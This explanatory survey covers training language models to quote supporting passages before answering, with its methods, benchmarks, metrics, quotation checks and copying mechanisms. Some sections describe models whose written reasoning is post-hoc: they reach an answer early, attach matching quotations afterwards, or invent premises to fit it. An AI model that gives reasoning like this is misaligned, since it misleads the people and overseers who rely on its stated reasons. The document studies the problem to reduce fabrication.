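# Training language models to quote their sources before answering, and whether it reduces fabricated answers

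## Grounded answers, quotations and what counts as fabrication

Grounded question answering means answering a question from documents supplied with it, rather than from what a language model learned in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component selects passages from a collection, such as a company's manuals or a set of medical papers, and gives them to the model with the question. These passages, called the model's context, may include supporting passages, from which a careful reader could derive the answer. The others are distractors, which often look relevant but do not help.

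A language model sometimes makes statements that nothing in its context supports, even when the context includes a supporting passage. Researchers mostly call these fabricated answers hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to train the model to quote the relevant sentences word for word, reason from them and then state the answer. Developers can build training examples for this from verified answers, which they know to be correct before anyone writes the reasoning, as in RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning).

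Training a model to quote its sources also teaches it to reason before answering and gives it practice at the task. If it then fabricates fewer answers, it is hard to tell which of these changes is responsible.

### Markers and quotations

One question in the dataset of Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, concerns a musician in the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" was due out, and asks which band that musician had belonged to earlier. Passage A is about an album by the band Malfunkshun, whose singer, Andrew Wood, later joined Mother Love Bone. Passage B is about Mother Love Bone and covers Wood's death. A model could give the right answer in any of these forms:

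- With neither marker nor quotation: Malfunkshun.
- With a citation marker, which points to a passage without repeating its words: Malfunkshun (passages A and B).
- With verbatim quotation: Passage B has "Wood died only days before the scheduled release of the band's debut album". Passage A has "lead singer Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone)" and names his band as Malfunkshun. The answer is Malfunkshun.

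The last form is a quoted rationale. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the passages, whereas a marker leaves the reader to open the passage and look for the relevant line. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further and argue that copied text is itself direct evidence of faithfulness. They measure copying with a copy share,

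κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|,

where |A| is the length of the answer and each |f| is the length of one stretch copied verbatim from the context. A 20-word answer with copied stretches of six and nine words has a copy share of 0.75.

An answer can misreport its source even when most of its words are copied from it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example based on a passage about 3D ultrasounds in pregnancy. The passage gives 20 to 32 weeks as the best time for the scan and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. A model advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". At least eight of those eleven words are in stretches copied from the passage, but the advice contradicts it.

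### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness to context is the degree to which an answer states only what the supplied passages support, whether or not the passages are true. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer from quoted sources. Their paper, *OCC-RAG*, illustrates faithfulness with a deliberately false passage in which Charles de Gaulle, described as a French general, wins election in 2022 as the first president of the United States. When asked who the first U.S. president is, their own model and a much larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, answered "Charles de Gaulle", which is faithful to the passage but false. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered "George Washington", which is true but unsupported by the passage. A 1-billion-parameter model answered "Donald Trump", which is neither true nor supported by the passage.

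Savkin and colleagues use the word hallucination only for the Trump reply. If a fabricated answer is one that the passages do not support, "George Washington" counts too. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) calls a departure from established knowledge about the world a factual hallucination and a departure from the context a faithfulness hallucination. Niu and colleagues used a strict standard. They had annotators mark any detail missing from the passages, even a plausible one such as a restaurant accepting credit cards, reasoning that models often get details wrong and that their memory goes out of date.

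An answer can be supported even if no single sentence in the source states it. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, defines a step as faithful to the context if each claim in it either has direct support in the passages or follows from them by valid deduction. The answer in the Mother Love Bone example is faithful in this sense, although it does not appear in any single sentence. The definition does not cover whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might take an answer from memory and then attach a matching sentence, which is called post-rationalization. The quotation would be accurate and the answer supported, but the quotation would have played no part in producing the answer.

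Some sentences in a reply don't need a supporting passage. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators identify the source of each statement in answers from four 2024 models. They traced 87.0% to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to the model's own preceding text (for example, a sum calculated from figures already given), 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the user's question. A test that requires a source for every sentence will therefore penalize some harmless ones.

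### Training methods

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each word a model produces depends on the words before it, so the written steps can change the answer. A quoted rationale is a chain of thought that contains copied evidence.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example outputs to make those outputs more likely. Savkin and colleagues, for instance, train only on the words of the example response, with the question and passages as input. This method teaches the model to imitate good answers but doesn't directly penalize fabricated ones.

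Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, using the starting model as a reference, and needs no separate reward model. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a response that follows a false passage with a "stubborn" one that follows the real facts, and trains the model to prefer the first.

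Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The model produces several answers to one question, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. A scoring rule that grades only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a grounded answer.

### What the benchmarks contain

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, which makes the dataset useful for building quoted rationales. In its standard setting, a model receives the two supporting paragraphs shuffled among eight distractor paragraphs.

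A model can answer some HotpotQA questions without working through every step. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) cites one that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the context is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The MuSiQue dataset contains about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, composed from simpler questions. Filters remove a combination if a trained model can solve a later step without the answer to the earlier one. A larger version pairs answerable questions with unanswerable counterparts. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each answerable question comes with 20 paragraphs, including hard distractors. Savkin and colleagues supply only ten, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

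ConFiQA, a benchmark by Bi and colleagues, tests whether a model answers from the context when it contradicts the model's memory. Each of its three parts has 6,000 questions. One part alters a single fact, another alters one fact in a chain, and the third alters every fact in a chain. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the passages provided, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The answer faithful to the context is therefore "Željko Komšić", while the answer from memory is "Charles III".

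FaithEval has 4,900 problems of three kinds. In about 2,400, a language model has edited the context to remove the answer. In 1,500, the documents contradict each other, and in 1,000, a fabricated text supports a false answer to a school science question. In a 2024 test, GPT-4o, released that year, answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any context. When given the false text and told to use only that, it gave the text's answer 47.5% of the time.

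All of these deliberately introduce a difficulty and test how models respond. RAGTruth instead contains 17,790 responses that six models produced without a planted difficulty. Human annotators marked the exact words that conflict with the source or have no basis in it, and labeled each case as evident or subtle. The question-answering part uses everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. Annotators found at least one contradictory or baseless passage in 29.1% of those answers, and baseless additions were much more common than contradictions.

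### What the measures count

Exact match is the strictest measure of answer accuracy. The model's output must equal the reference answer after standard clean-up, so the score is very sensitive to format. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Bi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat gave the context's answer 61.5% of the time but scored 0.5% on exact match, presumably because a chat model wraps its answer in a sentence. A differently worded prompt raised exact match to 54.7%, while the share of context answers rose only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to end with a bare answer could produce a similar jump. Savkin and colleagues accept a reply if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. This removes most of the format problem, though it can credit a reply that mentions the answer only to reject it.

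The share of supported sentences is a closer measure of fabrication. A support checker, usually another language model, judges whether a passage supports a given sentence. In the common version that Xu and colleagues describe, the checker reads the passages a sentence cites and gives 1 if the sentence follows from them and 0 if it does not. They object that such a checker gives full marks to a sentence about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script, even when a physics book is among the passages. In their tests, one widely used checker's scores correlated at only 0.41 with human ratings of the citations, partly because the human raters also considered credibility and redundancy, which the checker was not designed to assess.

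The memorization ratio applies where context and memory conflict. If P_o is the rate at which a model gives its remembered answer and P_c the rate at which it gives the one in the context, then

M_R = P_o / (P_o + P_c).

Replies that give neither answer drop out, as the de Gaulle example shows.

| Reply | True? | Supported by the passage? | In the memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles de Gaulle | No | Yes | Counts as context |
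| George Washington | Yes | No | Counts as memory |
| Donald Trump | No | No | Left out |
| "Not enough information" | Gives no answer | Gives no answer | Left out |

Bi and colleagues report a ratio of 94.8% for GPT-4o on the hardest part of ConFiQA. The model gave the remembered answer in 30.3% of cases and the context's answer in 1.6%, so the ratio covers less than a third of its replies.

Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to answer. Savkin and colleagues detect refusals by looking for the phrase "Not enough information". A model that always declined would score 100%, so refusal accuracy should be reported with a score on answerable questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests both by pairing each question with two contexts that differ only in the key information. A faithful model answers from one context and abstains on the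 other.

### Accuracy and fabrication

On an ordinary benchmark, the passages match the facts, so a correct answer from memory scores the same as a correct answer from the text. A misreading, an invention and an honest refusal usually all score zero. HotpotQA, which marks the sentences that support each answer, gave an early hint of how much answer scores miss. The 2018 baseline system got the answer exactly right on 44.4% of questions, but got both the answer and the full set of supporting sentences right on only 11.6%. Part of that gap reflects disagreement about which sentences count as support, since human workers reached only 52.3% on the joint measure. Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference text has the same weakness. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, unconstrained frontier models generally matched the reference wording better,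 and the study's diagnostics traced this advantage to the models' memory rather than the retrieved passages.

High accuracy also does not predict whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks evidence. In FaithEval, Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the original contexts but 7.4% when the supporting evidence was removed, even though it was explicitly told to reply "unknown" in that case.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, found the same split in commercial products. They loaded 1,000 documents into systems from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and asked 1,000 factual questions, 18 of which the documents did not answer. They asked each question three times, so there were 54 trials in which the documents had no answer. When the products answered a question, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. On the 54 trials, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 9 times, OpenAI's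 12 and Google's 53. Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Google's product and the other two is far too wide to be due to chance. Of Google's 53 unsupported answers, 33 were factually correct, and ordinary accuracy counted them as successes. Google's product had the highest overall accuracy of the three, at 96.8%.

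## How a quoted rationale is written from a verified answer

Datasets such as HotpotQA contain questions, passages and verified answers, but not the reasoning that connects them. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) had a strong language model, called the teacher, write that reasoning, quoting the supporting sentences. They then trained a smaller model, called the student, on the result. The teacher was GPT-4-1106, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from late 2023, and the student was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.

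### The RAFT recipe

To make one training example, a builder goes through these steps:

1. Take a question with a verified answer and find its supporting passage. A HotpotQA question needs two.
2. Add distractors. Zhang and colleagues used four.
3. Give the teacher the question, the passages and the verified answer, and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer.
4. Have the teacher put each copied sentence between the markers `##begin_quote##` and `##end_quote##`, and state the answer at the end.
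5. Take the verified answer out of the input, and fine-tune the student to produce the teacher's whole output from the question and passages alone.

For a share of the questions, the builder also leaves out the supporting passage at step 5.

The example that Zhang and colleagues print comes from HotpotQA. The question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The context, which they shorten for print, has one passage about the family, one about a hotel in Jakarta that the Ritz-Carlton company operates, and one about the Oberoi Group. The verified answer is Delhi. The teacher's output does four things:

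- It quotes the sentence about the family, which describes them as "famous for its involvement in hotels, namely through The Oberoi Group", and notes that this connects the family to the group.
- It quotes a second sentence, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", and notes that this gives the location.
- It infers that the family is part of a hotel company whose head office is in Delhi.
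- It gives the answer, "Delhi".

The inference needs both sentences, because only the first mentions a family and only the second mentions a city. It connects them through the group's name, which appears in both. The reasoning has 73 words, 33 of them inside the quotation markers, so its copy share is at least 0.45.

The printed prompt instructs the teacher to "provide a logical reasoning for that answer" and to label the reason and the answer, but it doesn't mention quotations. The prompt in LlamaIndex's *Raft dataset*, an implementation of RAFT for a software library that connects language models to documents, does include an instruction to quote. It calls for step-by-step reasoning, with any copied sentences between the two markers, and then a short answer.

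The LlamaIndex code departs from the recipe because it has no verified answers. GPT-4 generates questions about a passage and then answers each one from the same passage. It therefore reasons toward an answer instead of starting from a known one, and the student learns whatever answer GPT-4 gives. GPT-4 also writes the reasoning from the source passage alone. The code adds distractors only to the student's input, so the student has to pick out sentences from among them, which GPT-4 never had to do.

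### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

Asking a model to justify an answer it already has is older than RAFT. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to improve the reasoning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-J first attempted each training question without a hint, after a few worked examples. The researchers kept its reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they asked again with the correct answer as a hint, a step they call rationalization, and kept the new reasoning if it ended in that answer. They then deleted the hint, so that the saved example looked as if the model had solved the question without it. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept and repeated the cycle.

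The hint matters because a model trained only on its own successes learns nothing from the questions it fails. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own successful reasoning, and 72.5% when training also included reasoning written with the hint (rationalization). Rationalization also raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, so part of the last gain may come from more data. The hint made little difference on grade-school math problems (10.7% with it, 10.1% without), where it yielded usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions.

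Some probability theory helps to show what a known answer contributes. Let x be the question with its passages, r a rationale and y the correct answer. A model that works forward draws its rationales from p(r | x). By Bayes' rule, the rationales that accompany a correct answer have the distribution

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x),

so a rationale gains weight if it makes the correct answer more likely. Suppose a model finds both Oberoi sentences in 20% of its attempts and then answers "Delhi" 90% of the time. In the other 80% it quotes something else and answers "Delhi" 10% of the time. It is right in 18% + 8% = 26% of attempts, and 18/26 of those, or 69%, contain both sentences. Conditioning on the answer has raised the share of good rationales from 20% to 69%. But nearly a third of the rationales still arrive at Delhi from the wrong quotations.

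A teacher with the answer in its prompt only approximates this formula. It can also end with the correct answer even when its reasoning doesn't support it. Zelikman and colleagues saw this in runs where the training data included some hints. One question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the answer in the dataset. They also found true statements that were irrelevant to the question. When asked what a small dog is barking up after a squirrel has run home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree.

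When Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing the hint with more randomness in sampling, the model reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning more often. Training on those examples produced consistently worse models than training on the model's ordinary successes.

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, retrieved passages and the verified answer, and asked it to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. They then trained the same model on these explanations. Their method doesn't require verbatim quotation, unlike RAFT. It also supplies the answer for every question, whereas STaR supplies it only for those the model failed to solve unaided.

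Wei and colleagues also varied what the model saw when it wrote the explanations. They tested the students on PopQA, which has short factual questions, and ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need long answers. The scores measure how often the correct answer appears somewhere in the output.

| What the student trained on | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| Explanations from a fixed template | 59.6 | 46.3 |
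| Explanations written from the answer, without the passages | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Explanations written from the passages, without the answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Explanations written from both | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Explanations written from both, by a 70-billion-parameter model | 67.0 | 49.1 |

Withholding the verified answer lowered accuracy by about one point on each test. PopQA has 1,399 test questions, so a gap of that size could be chance. In the third row, the model writing the explanations hadn't seen the passages, so it couldn't quote or paraphrase them. Surprisingly, a student trained on its explanations still scored 3.5 points higher on PopQA than one trained on answers alone. Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from training on explanations of any sort, whether or not they draw on the passages.

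String matching may also overstate the gain, because a long explanation is more likely to contain the right string. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training with explanations beat training on answers alone by 9.1 points under string matching, but by 4.6 points when GPT-4o judged the answers.

### What the student has to do without the answer

Wei and colleagues train the student to maximize log p(r | q, D), the log-probability of the rationale r given the question q and the passages D. The student isn't given the verified answer, although the teacher had it when writing r. The drawback of this method is that the student learns to produce, before it has an answer, a justification that the teacher wrote after the answer was known.

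In the Oberoi example, the teacher already has the answer, so it can look for the word "Delhi" and work back to the family. The student must start from the family, find the name of the group, and then look for the group's head office. The rationale doesn't show the student how to search, because it goes straight to the right two sentences without mentioning the hotel in Jakarta or explaining why that passage is irrelevant. InstructRAG's prompt is better in this respect because it has the model sort the useful passages from the rest.

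Bezerra and Weigang (2025), in *LLMQuoter*, measured how well a student model can reproduce a teacher model's choice of quotations. The teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked quotations from HotpotQA passages with the verified answer in view. The student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, was given only the question and passages. They tested the student on 600 held-out questions, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Training raised the share of the student's quotations that matched the teacher's from 43.6% to 71.0%, and the share of the teacher's quotations that the student found from 48.3% to 68.0%. The trained student still missed nearly a third of the teacher's quotations, though some of these misses may be harmless, since different sentences can support the same fact.

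A student model can also stop quoting. Zhang and colleagues print one output from a trained RAFT model, which was asked which screenwriter with credits for "Evolution" also wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. According to the passages, David Weissman wrote both "Evolution" and "The Family Man", and Cage and Leoni starred in "The Family Man". The model correctly answers "David Weissman", but its reasoning puts Cage and Leoni in "Evolution" and contains no quotation markers. If the model had copied the sentence about "The Family Man", a reader could have spotted the mistake easily. We can't tell from one output how often trained models stop quoting.

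### Checks on the quotations

Most of these projects check only the answer, if anything. Wei and colleagues searched each explanation for the verified answer and found it in 98% of cases, counting only questions for which at least one passage contained the answer. LlamaIndex's code checks neither the answer nor the quotations, and Zhang and colleagues describe no check on the quotations. A careful builder can run four checks, in the following order.

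**Exact match.** A program takes the text between each pair of markers and looks for it in the passages. It should search the context that the student will see, because if the builder leaves the supporting passage out of that context, the quotation has no source there. The comparison needs to allow small differences in punctuation and spacing. In the Oberoi example as printed, the first quotation ends in a full stop that the passage lacks, so a strict match would reject a good example.

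A program that tolerates too many changed words can accept a misquotation. The second Oberoi quotation has 13 words, so changing one leaves 92% of them intact. If the program required only 90% of the words to match, it would accept "its regional office in Delhi".

The answer-match check removes any rationale whose final answer disagrees with the verified one. The Billy's train station example still passes because its final answer matches.

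**Sufficiency.** The builder gives a model the question and the quotations, without the passages or the verified answer, and checks whether it reaches the verified answer. The model should have the option to reply that the information is insufficient. Bezerra and Weigang ran this kind of experiment with quotations that Gemini had picked. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.5% of questions correctly from the quotations, compared with 75.8% from the full context. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.0% from the quotations and 57.7% from the full context, and a 1-billion-parameter one scored 62.2% and 24.4%.

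They present these results as evidence that quotations help models answer. That is a fair reading if someone has already found the right sentences, but Gemini knew the answer when it found them, and a model answering a user's new question does not. The choice of reader also affects how many examples a builder would keep. With identical quotations, a filter based on GPT-3.5 Turbo would discard 11.5% of the examples, and one based on the smallest Llama would discard 37.8%. Many of the examples discarded with the weaker reader would have adequate quotations but need a harder inference.

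Quotations need a length limit because a teacher model that copies every passage in full would pass the other three checks but teach the student nothing about selection. Bezerra and Weigang told their teacher to return "just the quotes, not the entire context". Anthropic's *Cite your sources*, a sample prompt for questions about a long document, tells the model to give the most relevant quotations before the answer and to keep them "relatively short". A builder can enforce a limit by counting words. The Oberoi quotations have 20 and 13 words, so they would pass a limit of, say, 40 words each.

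Two damaged versions of the Oberoi rationale show what each check catches. The altered version changes "its head office in Delhi" to "its main office in Delhi" in the second quotation. The Jakarta version replaces the second quotation with a genuine sentence from the distractor, "It is operated by The Ritz-Carlton Hotel Company." Everything else stays the same, including the final answer.

| Check | Original | Altered version | Jakarta version |
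|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Passes, if the program ignores the final full stop | Fails | Passes |
| Answer match | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sufficiency | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Length limits | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only exact match catches the altered word. "Main" is harmless here, since a reader would still get to Delhi from it, but a program can't distinguish harmless substitutions from harmful ones, so it should reject any substitution. Only the sufficiency check catches the Jakarta sentence, because the two remaining quotations don't name Delhi or any other city. A builder who used only answer match would keep both damaged versions.

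The sufficiency check can give the wrong result if the reader answers from memory. A reader may answer "Delhi" when asked where the Oberoi Group has its head office without relying on the quotations, and the Jakarta version would then pass. The builder can control for this by also asking the question without quotations. If the reader still answers correctly, its correct answer with the quotations doesn't show that they are sufficient.

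An irrelevant quotation can also pass the check if the others contain enough information. One of Bezerra and Weigang's questions is whether "Finding Dory" or "The Wild Country" came first. Gemini quoted one sentence dating "The Wild Country" to 1970 and another dating "Finding Nemo", a different film, to 2003. Neither sentence dates "Finding Dory", but all three readers correctly answered "The Wild Country", and the trained student picked the same two sentences as Gemini. A stricter check removes one quotation at a time. If the reader still finds the answer without the "Finding Nemo" sentence, that sentence was not needed. With HotpotQA, a builder can also compare the quotations with the supporting sentences that crowd workers marked, though a company's own documents won't have such marks.

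None of the four checks covers the teacher's own words between the quotations. In the Jakarta version, the rationale still contains the false claim that the Ritz-Carlton sentence shows where the Oberoi Group has its head office. If the builder had added the Ritz-Carlton sentence to the original two quotations instead of replacing one, this claim would have passed every check in the table. To catch it, a support checker or a person would have to compare each connecting sentence with the quotation beside it.

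The examples that fail strict filtering are likely to be the difficult ones. STaR used rationalization to try to get difficult questions back into the training data. So when a rationale fails, it is better to ask the teacher for a new one than to drop the question.

### HIRAG's format

RAFT's markers show that text is copied but not where it comes from. *HIRAG* (Jiao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses one pair of tags for copied words and another for the number of the source passage. A program can then look for the quotation in that passage and detect whether the teacher has cited the wrong one. The prompt repeats LlamaIndex's copy-and-paste instruction almost word for word, but adds that the reasoning may have at most five sentences and that the teacher should summarize any sentence too long to copy, giving only the source number.

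One worked example in the prompt, about medical insurance, shows how these forms differ. For outpatients, the reasoning quotes the rates for three levels of hospital. For inpatients, it quotes only two words, "uniformly 85%", and the rest of the sentence is unquoted, including the detail that this rate applies to employed workers. For retirees, it quotes nothing and summarizes two rules as a single rate of 92%, followed by the passage number.

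All three statements are reasonable readings of the passages, but exact match is mainly useful for checking the first. A two-word quotation is easy to match, but the match is weak evidence for the claim, which is mostly in the surrounding words. The summary has no quotation to match, so it needs a support checker, as an ordinary citation marker does. Jiao and colleagues also don't specify when a sentence is "too long" and should be paraphrased by the teacher. Paraphrasing keeps the reasoning short, but long sentences can contain conditions, and dropping one would change the meaning.

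A strong model writes their roughly 120,000 examples without starting from verified answers. It writes a question from the passages, then writes the reasoning and answer together. For questions that need an inference, it also sketches a solution when it writes the question, and uses that sketch as a guide when it writes the reasoning and answer. In one sketch, the model compares the ages of two Nobel laureates and already names the older one. These examples are therefore closer to RAFT's than they first appear, but the known answer comes from a model instead of a dataset.

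Jiao and colleagues check the answers afterwards. They have GPT-4 answer each question again without writing any reasoning, use another prompt to compare the two answers, and discard the example if the answers disagree. This will remove many careless errors, but similar models can give the same wrong answer.

The paper lists no check on the quotations, and its own prompt shows why one is needed. In the prompt's worked example of an inference, a passage describes a material called Alumax as "widely recognized as a premium aluminum alloy material". The reasoning puts the sentence inside quotation tags but leaves out "widely". The omission doesn't affect the answer, but an exact-match check would have caught it. The prompt therefore gives the teacher model an instruction to copy text directly and an example that fails to do so.

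## Why quoting first might prevent fabrication, and why it might not

A language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it, including any quotation it has already written. If the model has just copied "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", the word "Delhi" is only a few tokens back when it states the answer. Without the quotation, the model has to find the same word somewhere in several passages, and what it learned in training about other hotel companies competes with the text.

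### Evidence next to the answer

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ReContext*, tested the effect of repeating relevant sentences just before the question, without any training. Their method uses a model's internal attention scores to pick out the sentences from a text of about 128,000 tokens, and keeps the full text in the input. Across eight datasets and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mean accuracy rose from 24% to 30%. On HotpotQA the gains ranged from one to eight points. They also prove that, in a theoretical model that treats attention as associative memory, each round of repetition moves the model's internal state closer to the answer.

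Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had models recite the relevant information and then answer from the recitation without the long text. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 35.5% to 66.7% on grade-school math problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of unrelated essays. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about documents.

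Quoting a rationale doesn't remove the long text from the model's input, however. When Du and colleagues put the evidence right before the question but left 30,000 blank spaces in front of the evidence, accuracy still fell by up to 17% for Mistral and 20% for a Llama model. The smaller gains that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore probably a better estimate of how much quoting can help through placement alone.

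*Training With "Paraphrasing the Original Text" Teaches LLM to Better Retrieve* (2023) reports that Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on questions about long texts from 27% to 98% by adding the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The increase may have a cause other than quoting, since this opening also makes it harder for the model to decline to answer.

### How a transformer copies

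Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, do the simplest kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. If a passage contains "head office in Delhi" and the model has written "head office in", an induction head can make "Delhi" more likely to come next.

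*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that induction heads are for copying. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a transformer with just two layers can copy very long texts this way. It matches the last n tokens against the source and writes the token that followed them. The method fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the source. For a random text of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the chance of that is below

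L² / Dⁿ.

With 300 random letters and n = 4, the bound is about 20%. With n = 5 it is below 1%.

Real documents are less random, so two passages might both contain "is a hotel company with its head office in", followed by different cities. A model could start copying one sentence and finish with the other. Jelassi and colleagues found that trained transformers do fail when the repeated sequence is too long. An exact-match check would catch this error if it compared the whole quotation with a passage, but not if it compared only short stretches.

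In larger models, copying from a document seems to depend on a small set of components. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that fewer than 5% of attention heads regularly copy requested information from the input to the output. One test used a long text with a hidden sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. When they switched off these heads, the model fluently recommended something else. Switching off the same number of random heads had much less effect.

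Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on question answering and math. Switching off the copying heads badly hurt its step-by-step reasoning but hardly affected answers it gave directly, presumably because those came mostly from memory. This favors quoting, because a model that has to write out evidence must use the part of the network that reads the input. But they also saw these heads copy from the wrong part of the text, so although copying is easy for a transformer, it may still select the wrong sentence.

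### Commitment to a passage

A quotation also narrows what can plausibly come next. Once a model has copied 13 tokens about the Oberoi Group, an answer about the Ritz-Carlton would be an unlikely continuation. A citation marker narrows the continuation much less, and when it comes after the statement it supports, it can't influence that statement at all.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it decided whether to add a marker after a short answer. They swapped internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Strengthening the components involved restored more than 90% of missing markers, with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate processes in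 this model. Nobody can assume the same of quotations written before the answer, but the experiment shows why a correct-looking reference is weak evidence about how an answer arose.

Committing to a quote first can also do harm. If the model copies a distractor, it puts misleading evidence right before its answer. As with the Jakarta sentence, string matching won't catch the problem, because the quote does appear in the source.

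### A genuine quotation with the wrong conclusion

A model can copy a text perfectly and still use it poorly. Du and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to recite 1,000 multiple-choice problems, each followed by about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It recited 970 perfectly, the same number as without the added text, but its accuracy at solving the problems was 24.2% lower with the added text. Reciting and solving were tested separately, so the results don't show how accurate the model would have been if it had recited each problem before solving it.

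A model that quotes the right passage must still infer an answer from it, and that answer may not account for an exception or a date in the quotation.

### An answer that comes before the quotation

A model processes the whole question and context before it writes its first word, so it may already have an answer by then. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports tests of five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations just before the reasoning began.

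Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.9, but on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most, they were only 0.69 to 0.88.

Cox and colleagues then altered the models' written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, changing more than half of every model's answers on one task. A model may not need its written reasoning to reach an answer, yet still follow that reasoning when it supports a different one.

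When a model's activations were pushed toward the wrong answer, it sometimes invented a premise to fit, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Quoting offers some protection against invented premises, because a made-up quotation fails a string match, but it doesn't protect against premises that are true but irrelevant.

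These tasks involved no documents. In grounded question answering, an early answer isn't necessarily fabricated, since the model may have taken it from the passages. The risk is probably greatest for familiar facts. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already had a strong belief. Quoting first is therefore more likely to affect an answer about a company's unpublished manual than one about the capital of France.

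### Learning the look of evidence

A student model that imitates its examples could learn to put text in quotation markers and then answer, without learning to base the answer on the quotation.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, came close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned small models on questions about supplied text, using three versions of the training data. In the first, the reasoning named the type of question and copied the relevant facts from the text, then ended in the correct answer. In the second, the reasoning gave the wrong type and copied the wrong facts, but still ended in the correct answer. The third had no reasoning.

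| Dataset and student | Right facts | Wrong facts | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (simple stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates), Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
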